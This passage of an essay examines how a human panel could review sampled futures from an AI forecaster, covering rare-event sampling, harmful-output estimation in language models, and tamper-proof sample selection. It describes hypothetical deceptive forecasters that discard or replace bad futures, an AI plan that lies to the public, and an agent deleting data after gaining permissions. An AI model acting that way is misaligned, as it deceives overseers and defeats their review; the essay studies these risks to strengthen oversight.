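Hullman and colleagues tested hypothetical outcome plots, animations in which each frame shows one random draw. They compared these with static error bars and with static violin plots, whose width shows how common each value is. They assigned 96 people to each display. Viewers of the animation saw a new frame every 0.4 seconds and typically looked at about 90 frames before answering.

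The animation was usually about as good as the static charts for questions about a single quantity, but it was much better for comparisons. When Hullman and colleagues asked how often quantity B would exceed quantity A, the average error was 9 to 13 points with the animation and 35 to 63 with the static charts. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to trends, which would matter to a panel looking for slow drift.

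Hullman and colleagues tested no outcome with a probability below 5%, except one that practically never happened. They expect rare events to be easy to notice and count in an animation, but say their results don't clearly confirm this.

If they are right, a panel could use animation to look at far more futures than it can read. Charts of food per person in the 2,995 futures needed to look for a 0.1% catastrophe would take 20 minutes to watch at 0.4 seconds each, while the life stories would take 12 years to read. The famine would be on the screen for less than half a second, so a computer should also count such frames. Reviewers would still miss any harm that doesn't show up in food per person.

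Weather researchers have worked on how to choose a few forecasts that people can take in at once. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", an area with a 66% chance of containing the storm's centre. The cone widens because the storm's path is less certain further ahead, but Padilla and colleagues report that viewers often think the storm itself is growing. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a widening band of forecast harvests.

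*Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles* argues for drawing a carefully chosen set of tracks instead, to avoid this confusion. Liu, Padilla and colleagues (2019) developed such a display for hurricanes in *Visualizing Uncertain Tropical Cyclone Predictions using Representative Samples from Ensembles*. Because the display uses few tracks and conveys uncertainty through their spacing, it stays legible and has room to mark the storm's size and intensity along each track. Their experiment examined how the number of tracks and these extra markings affected people's estimates of storm damage. It did not test whether people could judge the probability of a 1% event, so it provides little evidence about whether reviewers could.

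*Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies* (2024) describes an automated method for choosing which of many forecasts to draw on a chart. The method did better than common techniques on several measures and reduced the number of overlapping lines. Methods like this could help a panel understand the usual range of futures, but they could leave out a rare famine, as the engineer's scenario reduction did.

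### Rejecting a plan is also risky

A panel that studies only futures in which the plan goes ahead may assume that rejecting it is safe. But a world without the plan could also have a famine, perhaps one the plan would have prevented.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe over 50 years is 2% with the plan and 10% without it. The panel sees 20 random futures with the plan and rejects it if any of them contains a catastrophe. This gives the panel a 33% chance of rejecting the safer option. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, expected deaths are 160 million if the panel always approves the plan, 800 million if it always rejects it, and about 373 million if it follows this rule.

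Now suppose the panel also sees 20 futures without the plan and prefers whichever side has fewer catastrophes.

| What the panel sees | Prefers the plan | Tie | Prefers rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 futures with the plan | 67% | – | 33% |
| 20 with it and 20 without it, drawn separately | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 20 matched pairs | 81% | 19% | 0% |

For a matched pair, the forecaster draws one set of droughts, elections and epidemics and simulates it twice, once with the plan and once without. The last row assumes the plan prevents four out of five catastrophes and never causes a new one. Real plans may cause some, so the zero is too optimistic, but matching would still remove much of the luck from the comparison.

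The experiment by Hullman and colleagues supports showing the two futures in each pair together. In one of their examples, A and B varied independently, and B exceeded A 59% of the time. In another, the average difference was the same, but A and B rose and fell together, and B exceeded A 85% of the time. People who saw A and B together in each frame misjudged the 85% by an average of 10 percentage points. People who used separate error bars or violin plots, which can't show that two quantities move together, were off by 60 points or more.

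Seeing risks in both options might also bring reviewers' choices closer to those they would make from stated odds. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap between choices based on samples and choices based on stated odds was much smaller when both options were risky than when one was certain, and nearly disappeared by one measure. This evidence is only suggestive, because more than half of the choices between two risky options came from two studies of money gambles.

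The comparison could also help reviewers who, like Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800, are shocked by unfamiliar customs. If the same customs appear in the futures without the plan, rejecting the plan won't prevent them.

Reading futures both with and without the plan takes twice as long, so the panel would need eight weeks to read 20 pairs, or four weeks to read 10. It would still learn little about very small risks. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% with the plan and 1% without it, two separate sets of 20 futures would contain the same number of catastrophes about 80% of the time, and that number would almost always be zero. To detect such a difference reliably, a computer would have to count catastrophes in thousands of futures of each kind.

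A forecaster could bias the comparison toward approval by choosing terrible futures to show what happens without the plan. The panel therefore needs the same protection against selective sampling for futures with the plan and futures without it. It also needs to know what the forecaster assumes would happen after a rejection. Governments might try a different plan, for example, whereas a forecast in which everyone does nothing for 50 years would make almost any proposal look good.

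Rejection can also be temporary. A 10% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.2% a year. If the designers could cut the plan's risk from 2% to 1% with one more year of work, the total risk would be about 1.2%, so waiting would be safer than approving the plan now. The panel should ask for a third set of futures, in which it sends the plan back and approves a better one a year later.

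## Searching for bad futures and weighting them by probability

A random preview would need about 3,000 futures to have a good chance of including a famine with a probability of 0.1%, and one person would need 12 years to read them. A computer can generate far more futures and search them for famines. The panel could then spend its four weeks reading 20 futures found by searching for bad outcomes.

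Reviewers couldn't judge how likely famine is by counting the famines in a set of futures found by searching for bad ones, but they could learn more about famine from that set than from a representative one. Ten futures with famines would show what triggers a famine, how many people die, and whether anyone could have stopped it, which twenty ordinary futures would not. People have to decide how bad an outcome is, but a computer can estimate how often it happens, as long as the search records how far it departed from random sampling.

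### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rare outcomes more often than they would occur, then gives each draw a weight that corrects for this. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the forecaster gives a future *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the search draws it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the future ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is

P = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

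The second sum equals the first because multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged. The second sum is also an average over the futures that the search draws, so a computer can estimate P by drawing *n* futures with the search, adding up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of those that end in catastrophe, and dividing by *n*.

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% and the search draws it half the time. Each catastrophic future has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each ordinary future has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. If 10 of 20 futures are catastrophic, the estimate is 10 × 0.002/20, which is 0.1%. If 12 are, it is 0.12%. The typical error is about 0.022 percentage points, and random drawing would take about 20,000 futures to be as accurate. In the set with 10 catastrophic futures, each of them represents 0.01% of the forecast distribution and each ordinary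 one represents about 10%. The preview should print those figures beside the stories so that the plan doesn't appear to have a 50% risk.

The weights also correct the average. When 1% of futures were worth −1,000 and the rest +1, most random panels of 20 gave an average with the wrong sign. If the search draws catastrophes half the time, the weights are 0.02 for catastrophes and 1.98 for the rest, and a panel with ten of each gives the true average, −9.01. Only about one panel in 50,000 would contain too few catastrophes to make the weighted average negative.

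A computer can calculate the weight of 0.002 without knowing the 0.1% risk of famine in advance, by using the probabilities of the separate events in each future. Suppose famine requires a drought, a crop disease and a failed relief effort, each with an independent 10% chance. An altered forecaster makes each one happen 79.4% of the time, so all three occur in half of its futures. Each event contributes a factor of 0.1/0.794 to the weight, and the three factors multiply to 0.002. The ordinary futures no longer share one weight, but their weights still average 1.998.

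Multiplying many factors can also make the weights erratic. If the altered forecaster's probabilities were off by 10% at each of 1,000 steps, at random in either direction, the final weight would typically be too large or too small by a factor of about 20. A few futures would then dominate the estimate. It is safer to alter the probabilities of only a few major events, such as droughts and epidemics, and let the forecaster fill in the rest as usual.

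### When the search misses a route to disaster

Suppose a crop disease causes famine in 0.02% of futures and a trade war causes it in 0.08%, for a total of 0.1%. The search produces disease famines in half of its draws but never produces a trade war. Each disease famine has a weight of 0.0004, so drawing more futures makes the estimate more precise but brings it closer to 0.02%, a fifth of the true risk.

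Suppose instead that the search does produce a trade-war famine, but only once in a million draws. The estimate is then correct on average, but any single estimate is unreliable. Out of 1,000 sets of 1,000 futures, about 999 contain no trade-war famine and give an estimate near 0.02%. The other set contains one, with a weight of 800, and gives an estimate of about 80%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and explain why the usual check, effective sample size, can miss it. Effective sample size is low when a few draws carry most of the weight. In the example, the disease famines all have equal weights, so they get a perfect score, and the trade-war famines don't affect it because they aren't in the sample. Training a search can make under-coverage worse, because as the search gets better at producing the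 disasters it has already found, it may produce the others even less often.

Mixing in futures from the unaltered forecaster helps a little. If one future in ten comes from it, no weight can exceed 10, so a single draw can't push the estimate to 80%. But only about 100 of 1,000 draws would then come from the unaltered forecaster, and there is an 8% chance that at least one of those 100 would contain a trade-war famine.

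A broader target helps more. Yang and colleagues recommend searching for a feature shared by every version of the event, even if that feature also occurs without the event. In their example, an AI agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data. A search can look for any attempt to issue the delete command, and a separate test can then discard the attempts that failed. For famine, the computer could search for futures with very low food stocks, whatever the cause. Many of these futures would be harmless, which wastes computing time, but a search that is too narrow can miss a disaster.

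### Multiplying the histories that are heading for trouble

Splitting methods leave the forecaster unaltered and change how many times it continues each partial history. If famine again requires a drought, a disease and a failed relief effort, and these can occur only in the first, second and third decades respectively, a computer could proceed as follows:

1. It starts 1,000 histories, each with a weight of 0.001. After ten years, about 100 have had the drought.
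2. It copies those 100 until there are 500, which share their total weight of 0.1, so each has 0.0002. It thins the other 900 to 500, which share the remaining 0.9.
3. During the second decade, the disease strikes about 50 of the 500 drought histories. Their total weight is 0.01. The computer copies them until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thins the rest again.
4. During the third decade, relief fails in about 50 of those 500. Their weights add up to 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

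The computer has found about 50 famines, whereas 1,000 random futures would contain about one. Many of the 50 share the same drought, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with 50 independent famines.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method of this kind developed in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the computer chooses which histories to copy, but a poor choice can make the estimate useless in practice. When they grouped partial texts at random, 91% of the runs found no examples of the event.

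Splitting therefore depends on early signs of trouble. The computer can use a drought in year 8, for example, to choose which histories to copy. But if a disaster strikes without warning in year 30, the histories that lead to it look like all the others until then, so copying gives no advantage.

### Measurements on language models

Several recent studies have tried these methods on language models, measuring how often a model produces a certain kind of answer, such as a harmful reply. They show how well the methods can find rare outputs when researchers can check the result, but none of them involves a forecast of society.

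Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first took one greedy answer, in which the model always chose its most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
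| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged by a single answer, and only repeated sampling revealed a difference. Similarly, a forecaster asked only for its most likely future could omit a catastrophe that it would sometimes predict if sampled repeatedly.

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Similarly, a program that searches futures for famines with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would report a 0.1% risk for a perfectly safe plan, so people need to read some of the disasters it finds.

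To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues altered a version of each model to make harmful answers more likely, then used importance sampling to weight its answers. This method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with 500 being enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only about once in the brute-force sample. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer.

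They found that harmless-looking changes in wording could greatly alter the probability of harm. For one request to Phi-4, a paraphrase raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. If a forecaster is this sensitive to wording, two descriptions of the same plan could produce very different estimates of the risk of famine. A panel should have the computer repeat the estimate with several descriptions of the plan and distrust the forecaster if the answers vary widely.

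Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. Random sampling would need about 100 billion samples to estimate such a probability to within about 10%. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalising it for differing too much from the original. Training used 38,400 samples per event. For GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in ten million, 128 further samples were then enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average. For events between one in ten million and one in a hundred million, random sampling typically needed more than 800 times as many samples as the method, even with the training samples counted.

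The results are impressive, but the test was much easier than forecasting a famine. The models were GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, both small by current standards. Most of the events were a particular word appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities separately. By comparison, a preview of one future with 50 life stories, each taking ten minutes to read, might contain 125,000 words.

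The method helped less when an event could happen in several ways. When three words had to appear in a fixed order, it needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than random drawing. When the words could appear in any of the six possible orders, the best improvement was 196 times. A famine could happen in far more than six ways, so the method may help even less there. With training included, the best gains were about 35 and 11 times respectively, and for the more common events the method was less efficient than random drawing.

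A factor of 15 is also a large error for a panel. If the true risk were 0.1%, estimates could range from 0.007% to 1.5%, or from about 530,000 to 120 million expected deaths. The panel would want many more draws before relying on the number, and it should also ask how the designers measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that a common measure, relative mean squared error, barely penalises estimates that are far too low. For one very rare event, the improvement by this measure was greatest where the estimates were worst. They use a measure that penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high.

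Liu and colleagues tested their splitting method on a small story-writing model that occasionally produced toxic text. For one prompt, about 13 of 1,048,576 random samples were toxic, so they estimated the true probability at 0.00124%. Averaged over 40 runs, the best versions of splitting came within 1–4% of this figure, closer than two importance-sampling methods. But a count of 13 has a typical error of about 28%, which is too large to tell which method was most accurate. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the probability itself, and splitting was at best about twice as efficient as random sampling on this prompt.

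Their more useful result for a panel is that samples aimed at one definition of harm can underestimate the risk under another. They first looked for stories above a certain toxicity score, then lowered the threshold, which raised the true probability from 0.0044% to 0.029%. When they reused the old samples, splitting gave 0.029–0.033%, but the importance-sampling methods gave 0.011–0.012%, about 60% too low, because they had targeted the old definition. An ideal search for one kind of event never draws anything else, so a panel that used futures from a famine search to estimate the risk of an epidemic would get a figure far too low. It would need a new search for each kind of harm.

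These methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Angell and colleagues had to alter the model's internal workings, and Yang and colleagues had to retrain a copy. Splitting can work with a harm score alone, although the best versions also used information from inside the model. A company that owns the forecaster might refuse all such access.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. It varies the prompt instead of sampling many answers to one prompt. It scores the answers to an initial set of prompts, keeps the prompts with the worst results, generates variations on them, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and a tenth of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Each step estimates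 the probability of a fairly common event, so no step needs thousands of samples.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for answers that waste computing power by running on too long. They also tested the open-weight models for endless repetition. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate. The prompts came from a mathematical formula that selects word fragments, and different versions of the formula gave substantially different probabilities. They therefore say their figures can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often real users would see the problem. If a panel varied the weather or election results in this way, its risk estimate would also depend on how likely it had assumed each variation to be.

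All these methods estimate the forecaster's own probabilities, so they can't correct errors in those probabilities. If the forecaster wrongly assigns zero probability to a famine, the famine would get zero weight even if a search produced it.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Extreme value theory can estimate the chance of something worse than anything in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use it to predict from a test of a few hundred or thousand requests how an AI model will behave after release, when it may answer billions.

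The method starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. That probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless. The next step is to examine how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The highest probability should then be about 0.2% among 10,000 requests (an exponent of about 2.7) and about 1.7% among 100,000 (an exponent of about 1.8). Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values in their test set. They convert each probability *P* into a score, −log(−log *P*), which makes the pattern a straight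 line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would elicit the dangerous information. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten with the highest probabilities, underestimated it 72% of the time.

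In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of answers to every request would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues combined a similar extrapolation with their own estimates of harm. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were again reliable.

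A panel could apply the method to severity by having the computer generate 10,000 futures, rank them by their worst food shortage, and use the top ten to estimate the worst shortage in a million futures. This works only if the unseen extremes follow the same pattern as the top ten. In the plan where an AI cuts off whole regions after two failed harvests, shortages might worsen smoothly as single harvests get smaller, then jump when a second harvest fails. If none of the ten worst futures included a double failure, extrapolating from them would miss the jump. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that requests after release resemble those in the test.

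### Futures made up for people to judge

A search can also look for the futures that would reveal the most about people's values. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed an early example, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). ReQueST makes up examples of what an AI agent might do, asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model to predict the labels. The agent then acts on those predictions. Because the examples are made up, people can label a crash without anyone having to cause one.

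Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain why typical examples aren't enough. A train is about to hit several people, and the driver can divert it to a track where it will hit one. A consequentialist would divert the train, while a deontologist might refuse to harm the one person. When a track is empty, or when the train is already heading for the smaller group, both make the same choice. Thousands of these ordinary cases wouldn't show which view the person labelling them holds, but one unusual case like the trolley problem would.

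ReQueST searches for four kinds of behaviour:

- Behaviour on which several reward models disagree, because a label there will change at least some of them.
- Behaviour that the reward models rate highest, in case they have mistaken something bad for something good.
- Behaviour that they rate lowest, to check that they have understood what is unsafe.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled.

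For each kind, the search maximises *J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ), where τ is the behaviour, *J* measures how well it fits the description, and *p* is its probability according to a model of the world. λ sets how much realism matters. If λ is 0, the search may produce nonsense that nobody can judge, and if λ is very large, it produces only ordinary behaviour. With λ at 1, an example a thousand times less probable than another has to score about 6.9 points higher on *J* to be chosen over it.

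In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. The experiment shows that well-chosen examples can teach an AI system efficiently. But Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label, so they did not test whether people can judge made-up futures correctly.

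An outcome preview could borrow all four kinds of search. For example, reviewers' reactions to a future in which one region starves so that the others can eat well would show whether they care mainly about total welfare or about the worst off. But ReQueST doesn't attach importance weights to its examples, so a panel couldn't use them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

### Values that the search doesn't know about

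Searching for famines is fairly easy because nearly everyone agrees that they are bad and a computer can recognise them. An AI may not recognise other harms as harms. In her objection to Bostrom's oracle, Katja Grace argued that if people's values are so subtle that the builders failed to convey them to the AI, the AI probably can't pick out the parts of a future that people would dislike. Having the AI highlight those parts helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where it lacks some detail of human values but can still point to the places where that detail matters.

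Suppose the AI has never learned that people object to being lied to. Its plan keeps the public calm with false reports about the harvest, and everyone stays well fed and content. When it searches for bad futures, it looks for hunger, illness and unhappiness. It has no reason to show the panel the lying, though it isn't hiding it on purpose.

An AI that searches for novel futures doesn't need to know which futures are bad, but it does need a way to measure how different they are. ReQueST compares the numbers that a neural network uses to represent each situation. If the forecaster describes futures only by their food, health, income and contentment, a future full of lies can have the same description as an honest one. Adding more characteristics would help, but it would also produce many futures that are new only in ways nobody cares about, such as different fashions or place names.

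Searching for disagreement among reward models, as ReQueST does, has a different weakness because the models all learn from the same labels. If none of those labels concerned lying, the models may all give high rewards to the false reports. They would agree for the same reason that the five weather networks trained without strong storms agreed.

Disagreement among real reviewers is more promising. Several small groups with different backgrounds could each read a few futures, and the full panel could then study the ones that divided them. If one reader in ten noticed the false reports and objected, the full panel would see them too. But people have to read a future before they can disagree about it, so this method can sort through dozens of futures but not millions. A computer could predict which futures would divide people, but its predictions would have the same gaps as the reward models.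 Searching for disagreement would also miss a future that horrified every reader equally, so it can't replace a search for the worst futures.

The best reply to Grace may be to look at the futures the AI rates highest. A system that ignores honesty will sacrifice it whenever a lie raises the score even slightly, so these futures should contain many lies. The AI doesn't need to recognise the problem, because reviewers who value honesty can. They can do so only if the false reports appear in the 50 life stories. If a story says "the harvest was good" because its character believes a lie, the reviewers will be misled too, so they need to see what really happened as well as what people were told.

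If the AI lies in most futures, a few random ones will reveal it without any search. A panel that reads 20 futures might therefore choose ten at random and split the other ten among the lowest rated, the highest rated, the most novel and those that earlier readers disagreed about. Finding no harm in ten random futures rules out only risks above 25.9%, compared with 13.9% for 20. But weighted searches can give much better estimates for harms that a computer can detect.

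The hardest case is a harm that is both rare and unknown to the AI. Suppose the AI lies only when two harvests fail in a row, which happens in 1% of futures. Random drawing will usually miss this, and a search for bad outcomes won't target it. But the computer can search for double harvest failures, since it can recognise a failed harvest without understanding honesty. It can draw many futures with unusual weather, epidemics, elections or technical breakdowns, weight them as before, and leave reviewers to judge how the AI behaves. The panel would still have to choose from far more unusual circumstances and combinations of circumstances than it could read about.

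## Taking the choice of samples away from the forecaster

If the forecaster can discard futures until 20 clean ones remain, the panel can't learn anything about the risk from those 20. The panel can prevent this by using a public dice roll to choose which futures it sees. Election officials in Colorado and Georgia already use dice to choose which ballots to check by hand, and much of their procedure could be used for a preview.

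### A draw that nobody can steer

Computers produce "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same program with the same seed always produces the same sequence. If a simulator gets all its randomness this way, anyone who has the simulator, the plan and the seed can reproduce a future exactly. A fair draw then takes four steps.

1. The forecaster commits to a simulator and a plan. It gives the auditor a copy of both and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. It also fixes the number of futures and the rule for choosing the 50 lives. It therefore can't switch to a more cheerful simulator after learning the seed, or claim to have lost the files if the draw goes badly.
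2. Someone rolls dice in public to make the seed. If the forecaster chose the seed, it could try one after another. For a plan that fails half the time, about one seed in a million gives 20 clean futures. The forecaster could find one by simulating about two million futures, because it could abandon most seeds after one or two.
3. The seed determines the futures. The simulator combines it with the number 1 to produce the first future, with 2 to produce the second, and so on up to 20. The forecaster can't discard a future without leaving an obvious gap. If it says that the seventh simulation crashed, the panel should count that future as a catastrophe, or crashes will become a way to hide bad results.
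4. The auditor reruns some of the futures and compares the results. This exposes a forecaster that replaced or edited a future after drawing it. The auditor should choose which ones to rerun only after receiving all 20.

If the plan fails 80% of the time, the forecaster would have to replace about 16 of the 20 futures to hide the failures, and rerunning any five would almost certainly expose a replacement. But if it fails 1% of the time, the forecaster will rarely need to replace more than one, and five reruns would catch a single replacement only 25% of the time. The auditor should rerun all 20 and save spot checks for the thousands of futures that only a computer examines.

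The auditor also needs the same hardware and settings as the forecaster, because large neural networks can give slightly different results on different chips, and one changed word early in a life story can alter everything after it. Each plan should have only one registered commitment. Otherwise a developer could commit to ten simulators and present whichever one happened to produce the most favorable samples.

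### Dice in election audits

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how officials can check an election by reading a random sample of paper ballots. After a 2011 election, Merced County, California, scanned 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student's software read the images. The auditors posted the software's readings online before the audit so that anyone could check that they didn't change. Four people then each contributed two digits to the seed used to select 198 ballots at random. The auditors' own reading of all 198 matched the software's, which was enough to confirm the winners for mayor and city council.

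Statewide audits work similarly. In Colorado, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). In Georgia, 20 participants rolled one die each (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). The order also matters. Colorado chooses which contests to audit by the Friday after election day but doesn't draw the seed until the thirteenth day, according to Verified Voting, an election group.

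Lindeman and Stark recommend involving several people so that one honest participant can foil an attempt to rig the sample. For a preview, each person could roll all 20 digits of the seed, and the group could then add their numbers digit by digit, ignoring carries. One fair set of dice would make the seed random, as long as nobody could choose their digits after seeing anyone else's.

### When to stop drawing

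Election auditors let the ballots drawn so far determine how many more they sample. In one version of the audit, they keep a running score, *T*, which starts at 1. If the reported winner got 60% of the vote, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.18 and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit ends and confirms the result when *T* passes 9.9. If *T* falls below 0.011, officials count every ballot by hand. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit confirms the result is at most 10%. This maximum is called the risk limit.

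When the winner actually received 60% of the vote, the audit examines 120 ballots on average. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California.

A panel could use the same kind of rule to decide whether a plan's risk of catastrophe is below 1%. A computer would multiply *T* by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, for each clean future, and divide it by 10 for each catastrophe. Each factor is the probability of that result under a 0.1% risk divided by its probability under a 1% risk. If the panel approves the plan only when *T* reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever approving a plan whose risk is 1% or more.

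A plan would pass after 332 clean futures in a row, compared with 299 when the panel fixes the number beforehand. The extra 33 are needed because the panel can check the score at any time and carry on after a bad result. After one catastrophe, the plan would need about 254 more clean futures. A plan with a true risk of 0.1% would pass after about 445 futures on average.

Election auditors can always fall back on a full count. The panel can't count every possible future, so it has to set a limit and reject any plan that hasn't passed by then. Auditors also have an easier job because most elections have comfortable margins. In audits like Merced's, if auditors find no errors, they need to check 96 ballots when the margin is 5% and 2,400 when it is 0.2%. A panel looking for a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance needs a large sample, as an auditor does in an extremely close election.

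### What the dice can't show

The four steps prove only that the futures came from the committed simulator, not that the simulator is accurate or complete. A simulator that always ends a crop disease within a month would pass every check, and so would one that contains no information about the disease.

Lindeman and Stark point out a similar limit in election audits. They write that an audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody altered, added or lost ballots. But a well-kept paper ballot records what the voter wanted, independently of the machine that counted it. The preview has no such record, so a rerun only compares the simulator with itself. The auditor can test the committed simulator on past events, but that test has all the weaknesses of an ordinary forecasting record.

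### Asking the forecaster to prove its claim

The panel might hope to avoid hundreds of draws by having the forecaster prove that the risk is low. Computer scientists study such arrangements as interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that may lie. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) applies the idea to probability distributions. The prover knows the whole distribution, while the checker can only draw samples from it. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim at least two-thirds of the time, and any prover must fail at least two-thirds of the time when the claim is far from true.

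In one of their examples, the prover claims that a distribution over whole numbers never produces both of two neighbouring numbers, such as 7 and 8. The checker draws some numbers, secretly tosses a coin for each, and adds 1 if it lands heads. It then asks the prover which numbers it changed. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell. If 7 and 8 are both possible, an 8 might be an original 8 or a 7 with 1 added, and the prover has to guess.

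Suppose 40% of draws come from pairs of equally likely neighbours. The prover has to guess on half of those and gets half the guesses wrong, so it makes a mistake on 10% of the samples. With thirty samples, the checker would catch at least one mistake 96% of the time, however many possible outcomes the distribution covers. Without a prover, the number of samples the checker needs would grow roughly with the square root of the number of possible outcomes.

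This test depends on the checker keeping its random choices secret. Chiesa and Gur show that a checker who reveals them immediately can save far fewer samples. The random draws that select the futures have to be public, but an auditor should keep its other choices secret until the forecaster has answered.

*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) shows that a checker can verify claims about how many outcomes are possible, how unpredictable the distribution is, and how far it is from uniform. With *N* possible outcomes, the checker needs about √*N* samples, while estimating these quantities unaided takes about *N*/log *N*. For a million kinds of future, that is roughly 1,000 samples instead of 72,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

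The method works for any label-invariant property, one that stays the same if someone renames the outcomes. "The probability of catastrophe is below *p*" isn't label-invariant. If a boom has a probability of 30% and a famine 0.1%, swapping their names leaves the same list of probabilities but makes famine 300 times as likely.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gives a later method that does cover the claim. It works for any property that a computer can check efficiently from a full list of outcomes and their probabilities, assuming that the prover can't break standard cryptography. The claim qualifies because a computer could add up the probabilities of all the catastrophes on such a list. But with *N* kinds of future, the checker needs about √*N*/ρ² samples, where ρ is the smallest difference it must detect. To detect a 1% risk among a million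 kinds of future, it would need about 10 million samples, whereas random drawing needs 299.

No protocol of this kind could do much better than random drawing. Two plans might be identical except that the first is safe and the second has a 1% chance of famine. A dishonest forecaster presenting the second plan can answer every question exactly as an honest one would for the first, so the checker can catch it only by drawing a sample in which the famine happens.

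In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) found that a claim can take far fewer samples to verify when it is reversed. Verifying that a distribution over *N* outcomes is uniform takes about √*N* samples, while verifying that it is far from uniform takes a constant number. Reversing the claim about catastrophe doesn't help, because a checker that has drawn only futures without a catastrophe still can't tell the two plans apart.

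### A second system that looks for worse futures

"AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge, who may know less than either, decides between them. For a preview, the forecaster would debate a challenger, which would be rewarded for describing a future worse than any in the preview and getting the forecaster to concede that that future is probable enough to matter.

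Any future described in full detail has a probability close to zero, so the challenger should describe a kind of future, such as "a crop disease kills at least a billion people". The challenger's reward could be the number of deaths multiplied by the probability the forecaster concedes. A billion deaths at 0.1% would score a million. The reward should count only risk that the plan adds. Otherwise, the challenger could score by listing disasters that are just as likely without the plan. The challenger can also bring in outside evidence, such as research on a disease the forecaster has left out, which a search of the forecaster's own distribution cannot do.

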